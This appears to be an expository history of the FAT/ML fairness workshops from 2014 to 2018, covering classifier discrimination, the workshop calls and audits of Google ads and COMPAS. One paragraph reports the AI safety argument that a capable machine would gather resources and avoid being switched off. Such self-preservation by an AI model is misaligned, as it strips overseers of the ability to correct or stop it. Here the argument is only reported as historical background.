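# The FAT/ML workshops and the separate track of fairness and accountability research, 2014–2018

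## Algorithmic fairness and AI safety before the first workshop

FAT/ML, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, was a series of five academic workshops that ran from 2014 to 2018. Participants studied how software that learns from data can disadvantage some groups, and what it would take for outsiders to check such software and hold its owners responsible. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, whose doctorate was in media and communication, organised the first workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014. It was part of NIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference renamed NeurIPS in late 2018. In February 2018 the organisers and several allied groups started a separate conference, FAT*, now called FAccT.

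In the same years, other researchers were organising around the worry that future AI systems, much more capable than any that then existed, might slip out of human control. The two communities, neither of them well established in 2014, came to be called AI ethics and AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the two dominant and "divisive" camps of one broader field.

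### How a classifier comes to discriminate

Most of the systems that worried the FAT/ML researchers were classifiers. A classifier is a rule that uses facts about a person (schooling, job history, address) to guess something not yet known, such as whether the person will do well in a job or repay a loan. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook that Barocas and Hardt later wrote with Arvind Narayanan, calls the known facts X, the true outcome Y, and the classifier f, so that its guess is f(X). A learning algorithm finds f by looking through past cases in which both X and Y were recorded for a rule that predicts Y from X with few errors. The system's owner then applies that rule to new people.

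The trouble starts with the recorded answers. An employer has no direct record of who is a good worker, so a classifier is trained to reproduce managers' past hiring decisions and ratings. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US employment discrimination agency the example of an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A classifier trained on those decisions will learn to mark such graduates down.

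At the first workshop, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler used the example of a model that sorts résumés to explain why deleting race and sex from the data does not prevent discrimination. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who was in the audience, summarised the talk on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She wrote that if race is taken out but the zip code is left in, the effect of past racism remains.

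A hypothetical firm shows how a classifier can discriminate without data on race. The firm has 1,000 past applicants, 500 white and 500 black, all equally qualified. Its managers hired 40% of the white applicants and 20% of the black ones. The city is segregated, so 450 of the white applicants live in a northern postcode and 50 in a southern one, and the numbers are reversed for black applicants. The firm deletes the race column and trains a classifier on the remaining data. In those records, 190 of the 500 northerners (38%) were hired, compared with 110 of the 500 southerners (22%). Postcode therefore predicts hiring, and the classifier gives northerners a higher score. If the firm now interviews only people from the northern postcode, 90% of white applicants and 10% of black applicants get an interview, a ratio of nine to one, compared with two to one in the managers' hiring.

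A real firm would have hundreds of features, which makes deletion even less useful. Each feature may be only weakly correlated with sex or race. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. Enough of these features together identify a person's group quite accurately. A learning algorithm trained without the race column can then learn much the same rule from the other columns.

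A model can disadvantage a protected group even when its training records are not tainted. Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. That finding may well have been correct, but distance also correlated with race because American neighbourhoods are segregated. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv dropped the factor while other companies went on using it. They call a model "too good" when it predicts accurately but still shuts out a protected group. US law on disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking rules that disadvantage such a group, handles this case badly because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts something the job requires. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to determine how much correlation with race is too much.

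In *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay for general readers published a few months before the workshop, Hardt described another way classifiers can be unfair. Classifiers improve with more examples, and there are by definition fewer examples of minorities. He imagined a social network that tries to spot fake user names. A short, common name is a good sign of a real person among white Americans but a poor one in groups whose names are more varied. Such a system could look excellent, with an overall error rate of 5%. But if unusual names make up a tenth of the total, it could have that error rate while getting every common name right and half of the unusual ones wrong.

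None of this shows that software is worse than the people it replaces. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially unequal than manual underwriting. Hardt disputed a narrower belief, that machine learning is fair by default because equations take no account of skin colour.

### What the words meant

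Hardt and Barocas did not define fairness, accountability or transparency, the three terms in their workshop's title. Their call for the workshop, which is still on the NeurIPS website, consists mostly of questions that suggest what each term covered. Under fairness, they asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal properties would be worth calling fair. They were concerned with discriminatory effects, whether intended or not. Under transparency, they asked for classifiers that people can interpret, and whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public knew which signals it used. For example, applicants who learn that a certain keyword raises their score will add it. Accountability was the least developed of the three. The closest question was whether there were practical methods to test a classifier for compliance with a policy.

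Diakopoulos, Friedler, Barocas and colleagues later gave a fuller definition in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. Accountability, in their definition, included an obligation to report, explain or justify automated decisions and to mitigate the harm those decisions cause. They wanted a named person to be responsible for fixing problems, and they rejected "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. They deliberately left some terms vague so that the principles would fit many settings.

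In this literature, an audit tests a working system from outside. The auditor may feed in controlled inputs, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or analyse decisions the system has already made. Neither method requires access to the code, but the owner's cooperation helps, and Diakopoulos and colleagues asked companies to write terms of service that permit such tests.

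Two statistical terms come up often. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Suppose that 1,000 people leave jail and police rearrest 300 of them within two years. The base rate is then 30%. Suppose a risk tool had flagged 350 of the 1,000, and police rearrested 210 of those. The other 140, who were flagged but not rearrested, are false positives. The false positive rate is 140 out of the 700 people who were not rearrested, or 20%. People easily confuse this with the share of flags that were wrong, which is 140 out of 350, or 40%. Researchers would later argue at length about which of these figures should be equal across racial groups. Rearrest is also only a stand-in for committing another crime. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that nobody has data on who commits crimes, only on whom the police arrest,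 and that there is reason to think arrests fall more heavily on groups that the police watch more closely.

### Why start with a workshop

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and a paper in the main track of a leading one can establish a researcher's career. Researchers submit full papers, which other researchers review, often without knowing who wrote them. Leading conferences reject most submissions. NIPS (2014) accepted 414 of 1,678, about one in four. Papers on a new subject tend to do poorly because the reviewers specialise in established subjects and have no settled idea of what makes a good paper on the new one.

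Workshops take place after the main track. Organisers send a proposal to the conference, and if it is accepted they get a room and an audience that is already in town. They choose the speakers and set the standard for papers themselves. NIPS 2014 had 37 workshops over two days. FAT/ML had one room on the Friday and competed with 17 other workshops, including one on deep learning that filled four rooms. Some conferences also hold symposia, which consist mostly of invited talks on one theme and draw larger crowds because fewer events run at the same time.

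Authors also give up little by submitting to a workshop. Workshop papers are usually short and non-archival, meaning they don't count as formally published and can be submitted again elsewhere. The call for papers for the first FAT* conference allowed work from such venues, either unchanged or in a longer form. A workshop can therefore attract half-finished ideas that people would not risk submitting to a main track. But authors get little credit for workshop papers when they apply for university jobs.

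### Earlier work on discrimination by computer

A few people were already aware of these questions when O'Neil left her job in 2011 to study them, though she wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody else was. Statisticians and psychologists had argued about fair tests for school and work in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act, but the argument had largely died down by the end of that period. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* distinguished bias that exists in society before a system is built, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges only when people use a system in circumstances its designers had not foreseen.

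Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied discrimination in rules that computers extract from data. They showed that removing sensitive attributes is not enough to prevent it when other background knowledge is available. For example, a rule that denies credit to one neighbourhood can be discriminatory when combined with knowledge of who lives there. This is redlining, the old practice of refusing loans by district. They defined it precisely and tested their approach on a German credit dataset.

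Hardt also co-wrote the next landmark paper, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which appeared at a conference the following year. *Fairness Through Awareness* proposed that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. Given a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, an algorithm finds the most useful classifier that meets this condition. Dwork and colleagues described the measure as hypothetical, and obtaining it remained the hard part. The title is a rebuttal to the idea of deleting race from the data. Dwork and colleagues held that treating people fairly requires knowing something about how they differ.

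For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites that carried Google ads and recorded which searches brought up ads suggesting an arrest record, such as "Trevon Jones, Arrested?". On the site with more ads, names typical of black Americans were 25% more likely than names typical of white Americans to bring up such an ad. The ads appeared whether or not the advertiser's database held an arrest record under that name. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which brought up arrest ads 81% of the time on one site and every time on the other. Sweeney could not establish the cause. The advertiser said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, which left open whether Google's system had learned the pattern from the public's behaviour.

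These four works appeared in a journal on information systems, a data mining conference, a theory conference and a magazine for computing professionals. Chouldechova and Roth describe the subject in this period as a niche with a trickle of papers a year. Lawyers had also begun to take an interest. In August, four months before the Montreal meeting, Barocas and Selbst (2014) had posted *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a long analysis of data mining under US discrimination law. The people doing this work had no regular place to meet.

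### Long-term AI safety around 2014

Long-term AI safety was also small, and most of it went on outside machine learning departments. Bo and colleagues trace its intellectual roots to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a non-profit that studied the mathematics of how a highly capable machine might reason and keep its goals. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and published his book *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Cambridge had a newer Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and in the Boston area a group around the physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute that year. Much of their output was books, essays and technical reports.

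AI safety researchers feared a machine better than people at most intellectual work, including the design of further machines. They argued that great ability would not by itself give a machine humane goals, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They concluded that a goal its makers had stated slightly wrong could end in human extinction. The problem is somewhat like the hiring case, where a firm asks for good workers and gets people who resemble its past hires. But Sweeney could type in a name and count the ads, whereas the feared machine did not yet exist and could not be tested, so the case for worry rested on argument. None of the 37 workshop titles at NIPS in 2014 mentioned AI safety. The field's first large meeting with machine learning researchers took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, three weeks after the Montreal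 workshop.

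## What the workshop calls and programmes record, 2014–2018

FAT/ML never had a fixed home. Its organisers took the five workshops to five cities, each time alongside a larger event.

| Workshop | Date | City | Larger event | Main audience of that event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 December 2014 | Montreal | NIPS | Machine learning researchers |
| Second | 11 July 2015 | Lille | ICML | Machine learning researchers |
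| Third | 18 November 2016 | New York | Data Transparency Lab conference | People working on data transparency, many outside universities |
| Fourth | August 2017 | Halifax | KDD (very probably) | Data mining researchers |
| Fifth | 14–15 July 2018 | Stockholm | ICML | Machine learning researchers |

Most of these meetings left a call for papers that listed questions, or a programme that named the speakers. Both are good evidence of what the organisers wanted to discuss and whom they invited. But the organisers wrote both before the meetings, so they don't show what people said there, and a call doesn't show who read it and stayed away. The Montreal meeting is better documented because O'Neil described most of the day on her blog and one of the speakers, Hanna Wallach, published her talk.

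### A reply to the White House

At the start of 2014, President Obama asked his science advisers to spend 90 days reviewing big data, the collection and analysis of very large datasets, many of them about people. Their report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, came out on 1 May. In their workshop description in the NIPS programme book, Hardt and Barocas quoted its conclusion that these technologies "can cause societal harms beyond damages to privacy". The advisers wanted scrutiny of algorithms that determine eligibility, because these could discriminate unintentionally. The version of the description on the NeurIPS website adds the advisers' alarm about an "impenetrable set of algorithms" and its possible effect on people's autonomy. The advisers recommended that the government find more technical expertise to stop discrimination, and that researchers study how automated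 decisions come to encode it.

Hardt and Barocas wrote that their workshop "takes up this call", presenting FAT/ML as an answer to a policy document even though a small research literature already existed. They told machine learning researchers that core tasks of their field had become matters of policy concern. They described fairness, accountability and transparency both as constraints on the practical use of machine learning and as problems that might have new computational solutions. The promise of new technical problems was probably the stronger attraction for a NIPS audience.

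The organisers put four groups of questions to "the machine learning community", on fairness without loss of accuracy, interpretable classifiers, public scrutiny of a classifier's signals, and tests for compliance with a policy. They wanted the interpretable classifiers to be expressive as well, meaning able to capture complicated patterns, for example that a missed payment matters for borrowers with no savings but hardly at all for the rest. A loan officer can read a list of five rules, but five rules leave out most such patterns, so the organisers asked for both qualities.

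All four groups of questions concern a classifier that someone has already decided to build. The organisers did not ask whether some classifiers should exist at all, or who gets to choose the definition of fairness. They did plan for participants to discuss the "normative and legal issues", and they invited speakers from policy and law as well as from machine learning, data mining, information security and computational social science.

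### The day in Montreal

O'Neil was on the closing panel. She announced the workshop to her readers in the mathbabe post *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014), which also publicised a protest over the death of Garner, a black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold. She missed the introduction and the first two talks because of two cancelled flights, so her report of the day begins partway through Wallach's talk.

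In *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, a near-transcript of the talk, Wallach introduced herself as a machine learning researcher by training whose recent work was no longer traditional machine learning. According to O'Neil, Wallach wanted social scientists to work as partners with data scientists and machine learning specialists. Such a partner could help in the case of the firm that trains a classifier on its managers' ratings. A computer scientist can measure how closely the classifier reproduces the ratings, but a sociologist of work is more likely to know how managers arrive at them and whether men and women get the same rating for the same performance.

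O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that it would be adopted where it was needed. Bell Labs and Microsoft had long employed social scientists, she wrote, but finance had none and seemed unlikely to start hiring them. She therefore expected important models to be put into use without a social scientist involved. Wallach had also sorted models into predictive, explanatory and exploratory types, but O'Neil thought that many would not fit neatly into one. A recommendation system, for example, predicts what people will want, but often does so by exploring their consistent tastes.

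Michael Tschantz then presented experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising with made-up users. O'Neil enjoyed the discussion that followed about whether such a finding is "real". Google constantly changes its algorithm and advertisers' budgets come and go, so the same experiment might turn out differently an hour later. Real users are also harder to study, because they have browsing histories and are logged into several accounts. O'Neil did not think these difficulties were a reason to give up, and she wanted someone to take the 100 largest advertisers on Google and find out the race, income and education of the people who saw most of their ads.

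Friedler spoke next about how to remove the traces of race from data. After lunch, Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed using encrypted records to prove that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil noted that a firm could still apply an unfair rule consistently.

David Robinson and Harlan Yu worked in Washington with policymakers and civil rights groups. According to mathbabe, they had played an important part in the White House report to which the workshop was a response. Witnesses at congressional hearings used cherry-picked examples, and participants in Robinson and Yu's session decided that they needed cherry-picked examples of their own, because people respond to stories about innocent victims. The call did not suggest that the workshop would include such a discussion, but at least some participants wanted to win a political argument as well as publish research.

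On the closing panel, the computer scientist Foster Provost described an algorithm for explaining the output of a much more complicated one. In his example, it listed the Facebook "likes" that had contributed most to a model's prediction of whether a person was gay. Rayid Ghani, who ran a summer programme on data science for social good in Chicago, discussed a system that would alert teachers to students at risk of dropping out, and how open its workings should be. The panel and audience also debated whether lenders should publish their credit scoring models, who would benefit, and how borrowers would react.

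O'Neil was sympathetic to the workshop and pleased to find like-minded people there, and she admitted that she could not remember everything from the panel. Her account is still the best guide to the mix of people at the first workshop, where a cryptographic proposal and advice on lobbying Congress came up in the same afternoon.

### Lille, 2015

ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the other leading annual conference in the field. Its published programme (ICML, 2015) lists seven organisers for the second FAT/ML. Friedler, Kroll, Wallach, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian joined Hardt and Barocas. All five newcomers had either given a talk at the first workshop in Montreal or co-written work that Friedler presented there.

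Nine of the twelve invited speakers at Lille worked outside the United States: three at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, two in Japan, two in Spain, one in Italy and one in Finland. One of them, Salvatore Ruggieri, had published on discrimination-aware data mining with Pedreschi and Turini in 2008. By contrast, the Montreal talks that O'Neil described were all given by people based in the United States.

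Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a post on a Slovenian blog about big data, reproduces the call, which has six groups of questions. The organisers again asked about accuracy without bias and about formal fairness properties. They now also asked for ways to show how a model had reached a particular result, and whether anyone could certify that such an explanation exists.

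Another new question concerned sensitive attributes such as race. To check whether a lender treats black and white borrowers alike, someone has to know which borrowers are black. But collecting that information carries risks, and the law sometimes limits it. The last question was what ethical obligations researchers have when their models affect people's lives.

### New York, 2016

The third workshop took place alongside the first Workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency and the mostly non-academic Data Transparency Lab conference, rather than at a machine learning conference. *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* (2016), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes FAT/ML as developing techniques for the people who build algorithms, and the new workshop as studying existing systems, usually from outside.

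FAT/ML's own organisers made the distinction less sharply. In their *Call for Papers* (2016), they asked how to test closed systems from outside and how to reverse engineer them, and they particularly welcomed papers that would connect their workshop with studies of systems in use. One of them, Barocas, also helped the workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency when it had to move from Columbia University to New York University because no affordable room was available. CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* credits him and one other person with finding the new venue. The workshop accepted 15 papers, more than planned, with only six weeks' notice.

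The 2016 call is the first to group its questions under the headings of fairness, accountability and transparency. It has 15 bullet points, compared with four in 2014, and many of the new ones concern law. The organisers asked whether legal definitions of fairness are sufficient, whether anyone can translate them into algorithms, and whether researchers could get beyond the "80% rule". Under this rule of thumb, US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A firm that hires 40% of its white applicants fails if it hires 20% of its black applicants, a ratio of 50%, but passes if it hires 34% of them, a ratio of 85%, regardless of how it chose among the applicants.

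The organisers also questioned their own project, asking who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes an objective for a machine learning system, and whether there are dangers in turning fairness into a computational problem.

The series now had a programme committee to review papers, which had 13 members when the organisers sent out the call. They included Datta and Robinson, who had spoken in Montreal; Ruggieri, Krishna Gummadi and Sara Hajian, who had spoken in Lille; and Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit. Several organisers had changed employers. Of the six in 2016, Barocas and Wallach worked at Microsoft, Hardt at Google and Kroll at the internet company CloudFlare. Only Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were at universities. Most of the organisers therefore worked for companies, although the community wanted outsiders to be able to check companies'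 software. The questions in the call show no sign of having been softened as a result.

### Halifax, 2017

The evidence for 2017 is thinner, but FAT/ML's fourth workshop very probably met in Halifax, Nova Scotia, with KDD, the largest data mining conference. SoGood's *Related events* (2017), a list from a workshop on data science for social good, dates the FAT/ML workshop to August, and KDD met in Halifax from 13 to 17 August. A fairness paper from that summer also has the KDD conference heading. However, ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) did not include FAT/ML among the three KDD workshops it announced as highlights.

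The same announcement lists a keynote on the mathematical study of fairness, "What's Fair?", by Cynthia Dwork, first author on *Fairness Through Awareness*. The subject had gone from one side room at NIPS in 2014 to a keynote at KDD in 2017.

In the paper with the KDD heading, *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argued that any engineer with a dataset could write a notion of fairness into a system without giving anyone else the chance to disagree. They proposed two conditions for calling a system fair. Its makers must justify their definition of fairness for the setting, and the people affected must have a way to accept or reject it. A procedure for challenging individual results could meet the second condition, as could continuing work with a community to settle disputes.

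They then divided the subject into three questions: whether it is fair to build a given system, whether there is a fair technical way to build it, and whether its results are fair. They found that researchers had made progress on the second and third questions but had almost ignored the first. Their main example was software that infers mental health from social media posts, which could be equally accurate for every race and sex and still be unwanted. Many Facebook users objected when the company classified teenagers by feelings such as insecurity and worthlessness, although reviewers had accepted research papers on the topic, which might suggest that such software was acceptable.

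Skirpan and Gorelick did not explain what a company should do when the affected people disagree, which is likely in the cases the two writers cared about. For example, a bank's rejected applicants and its depositors may want different rules. Skirpan and Gorelick's criticism of the literature still applies to the first FAT/ML call, where every question presupposed a classifier.

### Stockholm, 2018

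The fifth workshop returned to ICML and was the first to last two days. FAT* had held its first meeting that February. The organisers addressed the workshop call to "researchers, practitioners, and policymakers" (FAT/ML, 2018). In 2016 they had mentioned only researchers and practitioners, even though policymakers' fears had been part of their case from the beginning.

One of the papers, *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018), describes a neural network trained to predict whether offenders will reoffend and to remove racial bias from its predictions. It was more accurate than COMPAS, a commercial tool for the same task, and came closer to fairness on two of three measures. Hardt and Barocas had hoped in 2014 for this kind of computational answer to a public complaint. Skirpan and Gorelick would have asked first whether courts should use such predictions. They had cited predicting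 reoffending as an example of a task whose objective people dispute, unlike finding tumours in X-ray images.

### How the questions changed between 2014 and 2018

The 2014 and 2018 calls both include a question about testing for compliance with a policy, and the organisers changed only "classifiers" to "algorithms". In 2018 they also asked what human reviewers would do with a model if they could inspect it, whether a firm can prove how its algorithm behaves without revealing the algorithm, and what evidence should satisfy someone other than the model's creator. Accountability, the least developed of the three terms in 2014, had seven bullet points in 2018.

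In 2018 the organisers still worried about public scrutiny of a classifier's signals, but they suggested that models could address the problem by relying on signals that are very hard to fake. An applicant can add a keyword to a résumé in seconds, but a nursing licence takes years to earn, so an employer can safely announce that the licence counts.

On transparency, the 2014 question about interpretable classifiers became a request for methods that manage a model's complexity or generate explanations. The organisers added the concern that a model open to inspection may reveal private facts about the people in its training data.

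The organisers had first asked which formal properties of fairness were meaningful. By 2018 researchers had proposed many candidates and proved that some of them conflict, and the organisers now asked how the criteria relate, what the trade-offs are and where each one fails. They replaced the question of how to combine accuracy with freedom from bias with two others: how to define and measure bias in the training data, and whether people could collect data in a way that limits it. In the hiring example, this means looking at how managers produce their ratings before anyone trains a classifier on them. The 2016 call had mentioned training data, but only as an example of a technical difficulty, and the question about collecting data was new in 2018.

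Causal inference, the study of what causes what rather than what merely goes together, was the largest addition, and the organisers gave it "special emphasis". In a system like Ghani's for schools, missing many classes in autumn might be a useful predictor of dropping out by summer. But if most of the absent students have jobs to support their families, a campaign against truancy will not keep them in school, while a grant might. A school cannot choose between the two using a predictive model alone. The organisers were concerned that machine learning's focus on prediction stopped its tools from producing useful recommendations. They asked how causal inference could help people reason about fairness, and how to design and evaluate interventions. They also widened the 2016 question about the 80% rule by asking for definitions of discrimination that do more than compare rates between groups.

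The two self-critical questions from 2016 remained, but "who decides" had become "who should decide", which changed the question from one about existing practice to one about legitimacy. Skirpan and Gorelick had described one possible danger of treating fairness as computation, which is that a model tested only for the groups its engineers thought of can pass as fair while harming another group.

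The workshop's declared method remained computational despite these doubts. In 2014, Hardt and Barocas hoped for "novel computational solutions". In 2016 the organisers wanted "computationally rigorous methods", and in 2018 they wanted the work to be "scientifically defensible" as well. They invited people to question the translation of fairness into mathematics, but the workshop's stated purpose was still to do that translation well.

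No question in the calls for 2014, 2015, 2016 or 2018 concerns machines that escape human control. The closest is about "autonomous experimentation", in which software tries different treatments on its users to learn which works best. According to Skirpan and Gorelick, Bird and colleagues argued in a 2016 paper that such software can expose people to worse outcomes and intrude on their privacy. Websites could already cause these harms. Because getting consent from every user was impractical, Bird and colleagues recommended outside review, similar to that of the ethics boards that oversee medical trials.

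### Why short papers, anonymous review and a new host each time

From 2015 on, the organisers asked for papers of four pages plus a page of references. Accepted papers went on the workshop's website and were presented as talks or posters but, as is usual at workshops, they were non-archival. This was especially useful for people outside computer science, because journals matter more than conferences in law and the social sciences, and many journals refuse work that has already been published. When the social scientist danah boyd invited colleagues to submit to the new FAT* conference, she told them that the non-archival option was key for anyone who wanted to send the same paper to a journal. In 2016 the FAT/ML organisers pointed people with well-developed papers to a special issue of *Big Data* that several of the organisers were editing, with a deadline six days after the workshop's.

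The 2015 call asked authors to remove their names from submissions, and in 2016 the organisers made double-blind review compulsory, which hid the names of authors and reviewers from each other. An open call with anonymous review gives a student with no connections a chance against the organisers' friends. The protection was imperfect in such a small field, because a reviewer who had attended the Montreal workshop could often guess who had written a paper. The organisers could also choose the invited speakers as they liked.

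The changes of host are harder to explain, because the organisers gave no reasons in the calls. Part of the explanation is that a conference does not have to accept a workshop again. ICML's *Call for Workshops* (2015) set deadlines of 27 February for proposals and 20 March for decisions. It suggested that workshops close submissions on 1 May and notify authors on 10 May, and FAT/ML adopted both dates. The organisers therefore had six weeks between approval and the deadline for papers, and nine days to review them. Moving also helped the workshop reach people who would not have travelled for fairness alone: machine learning researchers in Montreal, Lille and Stockholm, auditors and activists in New York, and data miners in Halifax.

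In 2018, the organisers of the NIPS *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* described it as a complement to a separate "FATML proposal", with more attention to regulation and the larger ethical questions. They offered to link the two, but they and the FAT/ML organisers agreed that there was more to discuss than would fit in two days.

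## Tests of deployed systems: advertising, risk scores and face analysis

In 2016 the FAT/ML organisers asked how to test closed systems from outside, which researchers and journalists were already doing. Audits of Google's job ads, a criminal risk score and face analysis software gave the community some of its best-known evidence that systems in use treated groups of people differently. Their figures describe those systems only as they were between 2013 and 2017.

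### Google's job ads, 2014

Tschantz's talk at the Montreal workshop drew on 21 experiments on Google's advertising. One of them, reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014), tested whether telling Google that a user was a woman changed the ads she saw. Google's Ad Settings page let users see and edit what the company had inferred about them, including their sex. Datta and colleagues wrote a program, AdFisher, that opened copies of Firefox with no history, so that each one looked to Google like a new person.

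AdFisher created 1,000 of these simulated users, randomly set half to female and half to male, and sent them all to the 100 top-ranked websites about employment. Each then loaded the *Times of India* website several times and recorded the text ads that Google placed there. Because the simulated men and women did the same things in the same order, any difference in their ads had to come from either the sex setting or chance.

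Datta and colleagues could run only ten browsers at a time, and Google's ads change from hour to hour, so differences between users' ads could have arisen by chance. They therefore ran 100 batches of ten and compared users only with others in the same batch. To measure how much the ads differed between the two sex settings, they trained a classifier on the ads of 900 users to predict a user's setting from the ads alone. It was correct for 93% of the other 100 users, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

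To find out how often luck could produce such a score, they shuffled the labels "male" and "female" within each batch and checked the classifier against the shuffled labels, a million times. If the setting had no effect on the ads, the classifier should do no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. Almost no shuffle did as well as the true labels. After correcting for having run five experiments on sex, they put the probability of such a result by luck below 0.00005.

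Most of the difference came from two ads for one career coaching service, which promised jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The more common ad reached 402 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women. The ads most associated with the women were for a general jobs site and a car dealer. Sweeney had to suspect beforehand that arrest ads were worth counting, whereas AdFisher identified the coaching ads without anyone specifying them in advance.

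O'Neil had wondered in Montreal whether such a finding would hold up if the experiment were repeated an hour later. Datta and colleagues had repeated theirs in July, two months after the original, and found no significant difference. The coaching service had almost stopped advertising by then, and its ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to men, but that was too few for the test to find a significant difference. Three other versions of the experiment also found no significant difference. In one the users skipped the employment sites, in another they collected ads from the *Guardian*, and in the third they visited popular websites first. Only one of the five experiments therefore found a significant difference, and it depended on a single advertiser's campaign in May 2014. The result is weak evidence about how Google treated women in general, although it is good evidence about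 that campaign.

A changing system can still give stable results. In another experiment, half of the simulated users visited websites about substance abuse. They then saw ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, but their Ad Settings pages stayed empty. The other half never saw the centre's ads. This result held up in three further versions of the experiment in July, including one on the *Guardian*. Datta and colleagues suspected that the centre was paying for its ads to follow people who had visited its website.

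Neither experiment could identify who was responsible. O'Neil pointed out on mathbabe that the well-paid jobs were really coaching sessions, and that the advertiser might have decided men were more willing to pay for them. Google's rules allowed advertisers to choose an audience by sex. Or the advertiser might not have asked to target men, and software at either company might have learned that men clicked on the ads more often. Datta and colleagues could see the ads but not the bids and instructions behind them. They would have blamed both companies if Google had made it easy for the advertiser to exclude women, and only the advertiser if the advertiser had got round Google's safeguards. They thought the most likely explanation was that Google had lost control of a huge automated system.

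The users were also artificial. Real people have browsing histories, and Datta and colleagues did not claim that an ordinary woman looking for work would see the same gap.

### The COMPAS risk score, 2016

Participants in Montreal had wanted stories about people wronged by software, and in May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom in New York, published several in *Machine Bias*. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old in Florida who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. A computer program rated her risk of committing another crime at 8 out of 10. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man arrested for shoplifting, who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

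The program was COMPAS, sold by Northpointe. Broward County, where both of them lived, used its scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Some judges elsewhere used them in sentencing. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given originally without COMPAS.

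ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the score on thousands of people. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They searched about 80,000 court records by name and date of birth to find out what happened to each person next. A random check of 400 cases found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. This definition followed Northpointe's own description of what the score was meant to predict.

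That left 7,214 people for the comparison of errors. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as warnings.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Share of these scored medium or high | 45% (805) | 23% (349) |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
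| Share of these scored low | 28% (532) | 48% (461) |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of these with a new arrest | 63% (1,369) | 59% (505) |

ProPublica based its story on the false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

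Northpointe, later renamed equivant, answered with a 37-page paper. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on the last line of the table, which shows predictive parity: a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about 60% of the time, whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe argued that false positive rates were of no practical use to the people who work with the scores. That view has some basis, because a judge sees a score and wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again. The false positive rate describes people who will have no new arrest, and a judge can't identify those people in advance.

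ProPublica replied that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had a 45% chance of a bad score, compared with 23% for similar white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because an imperfect score cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness when police rearrest one group more often than the other.

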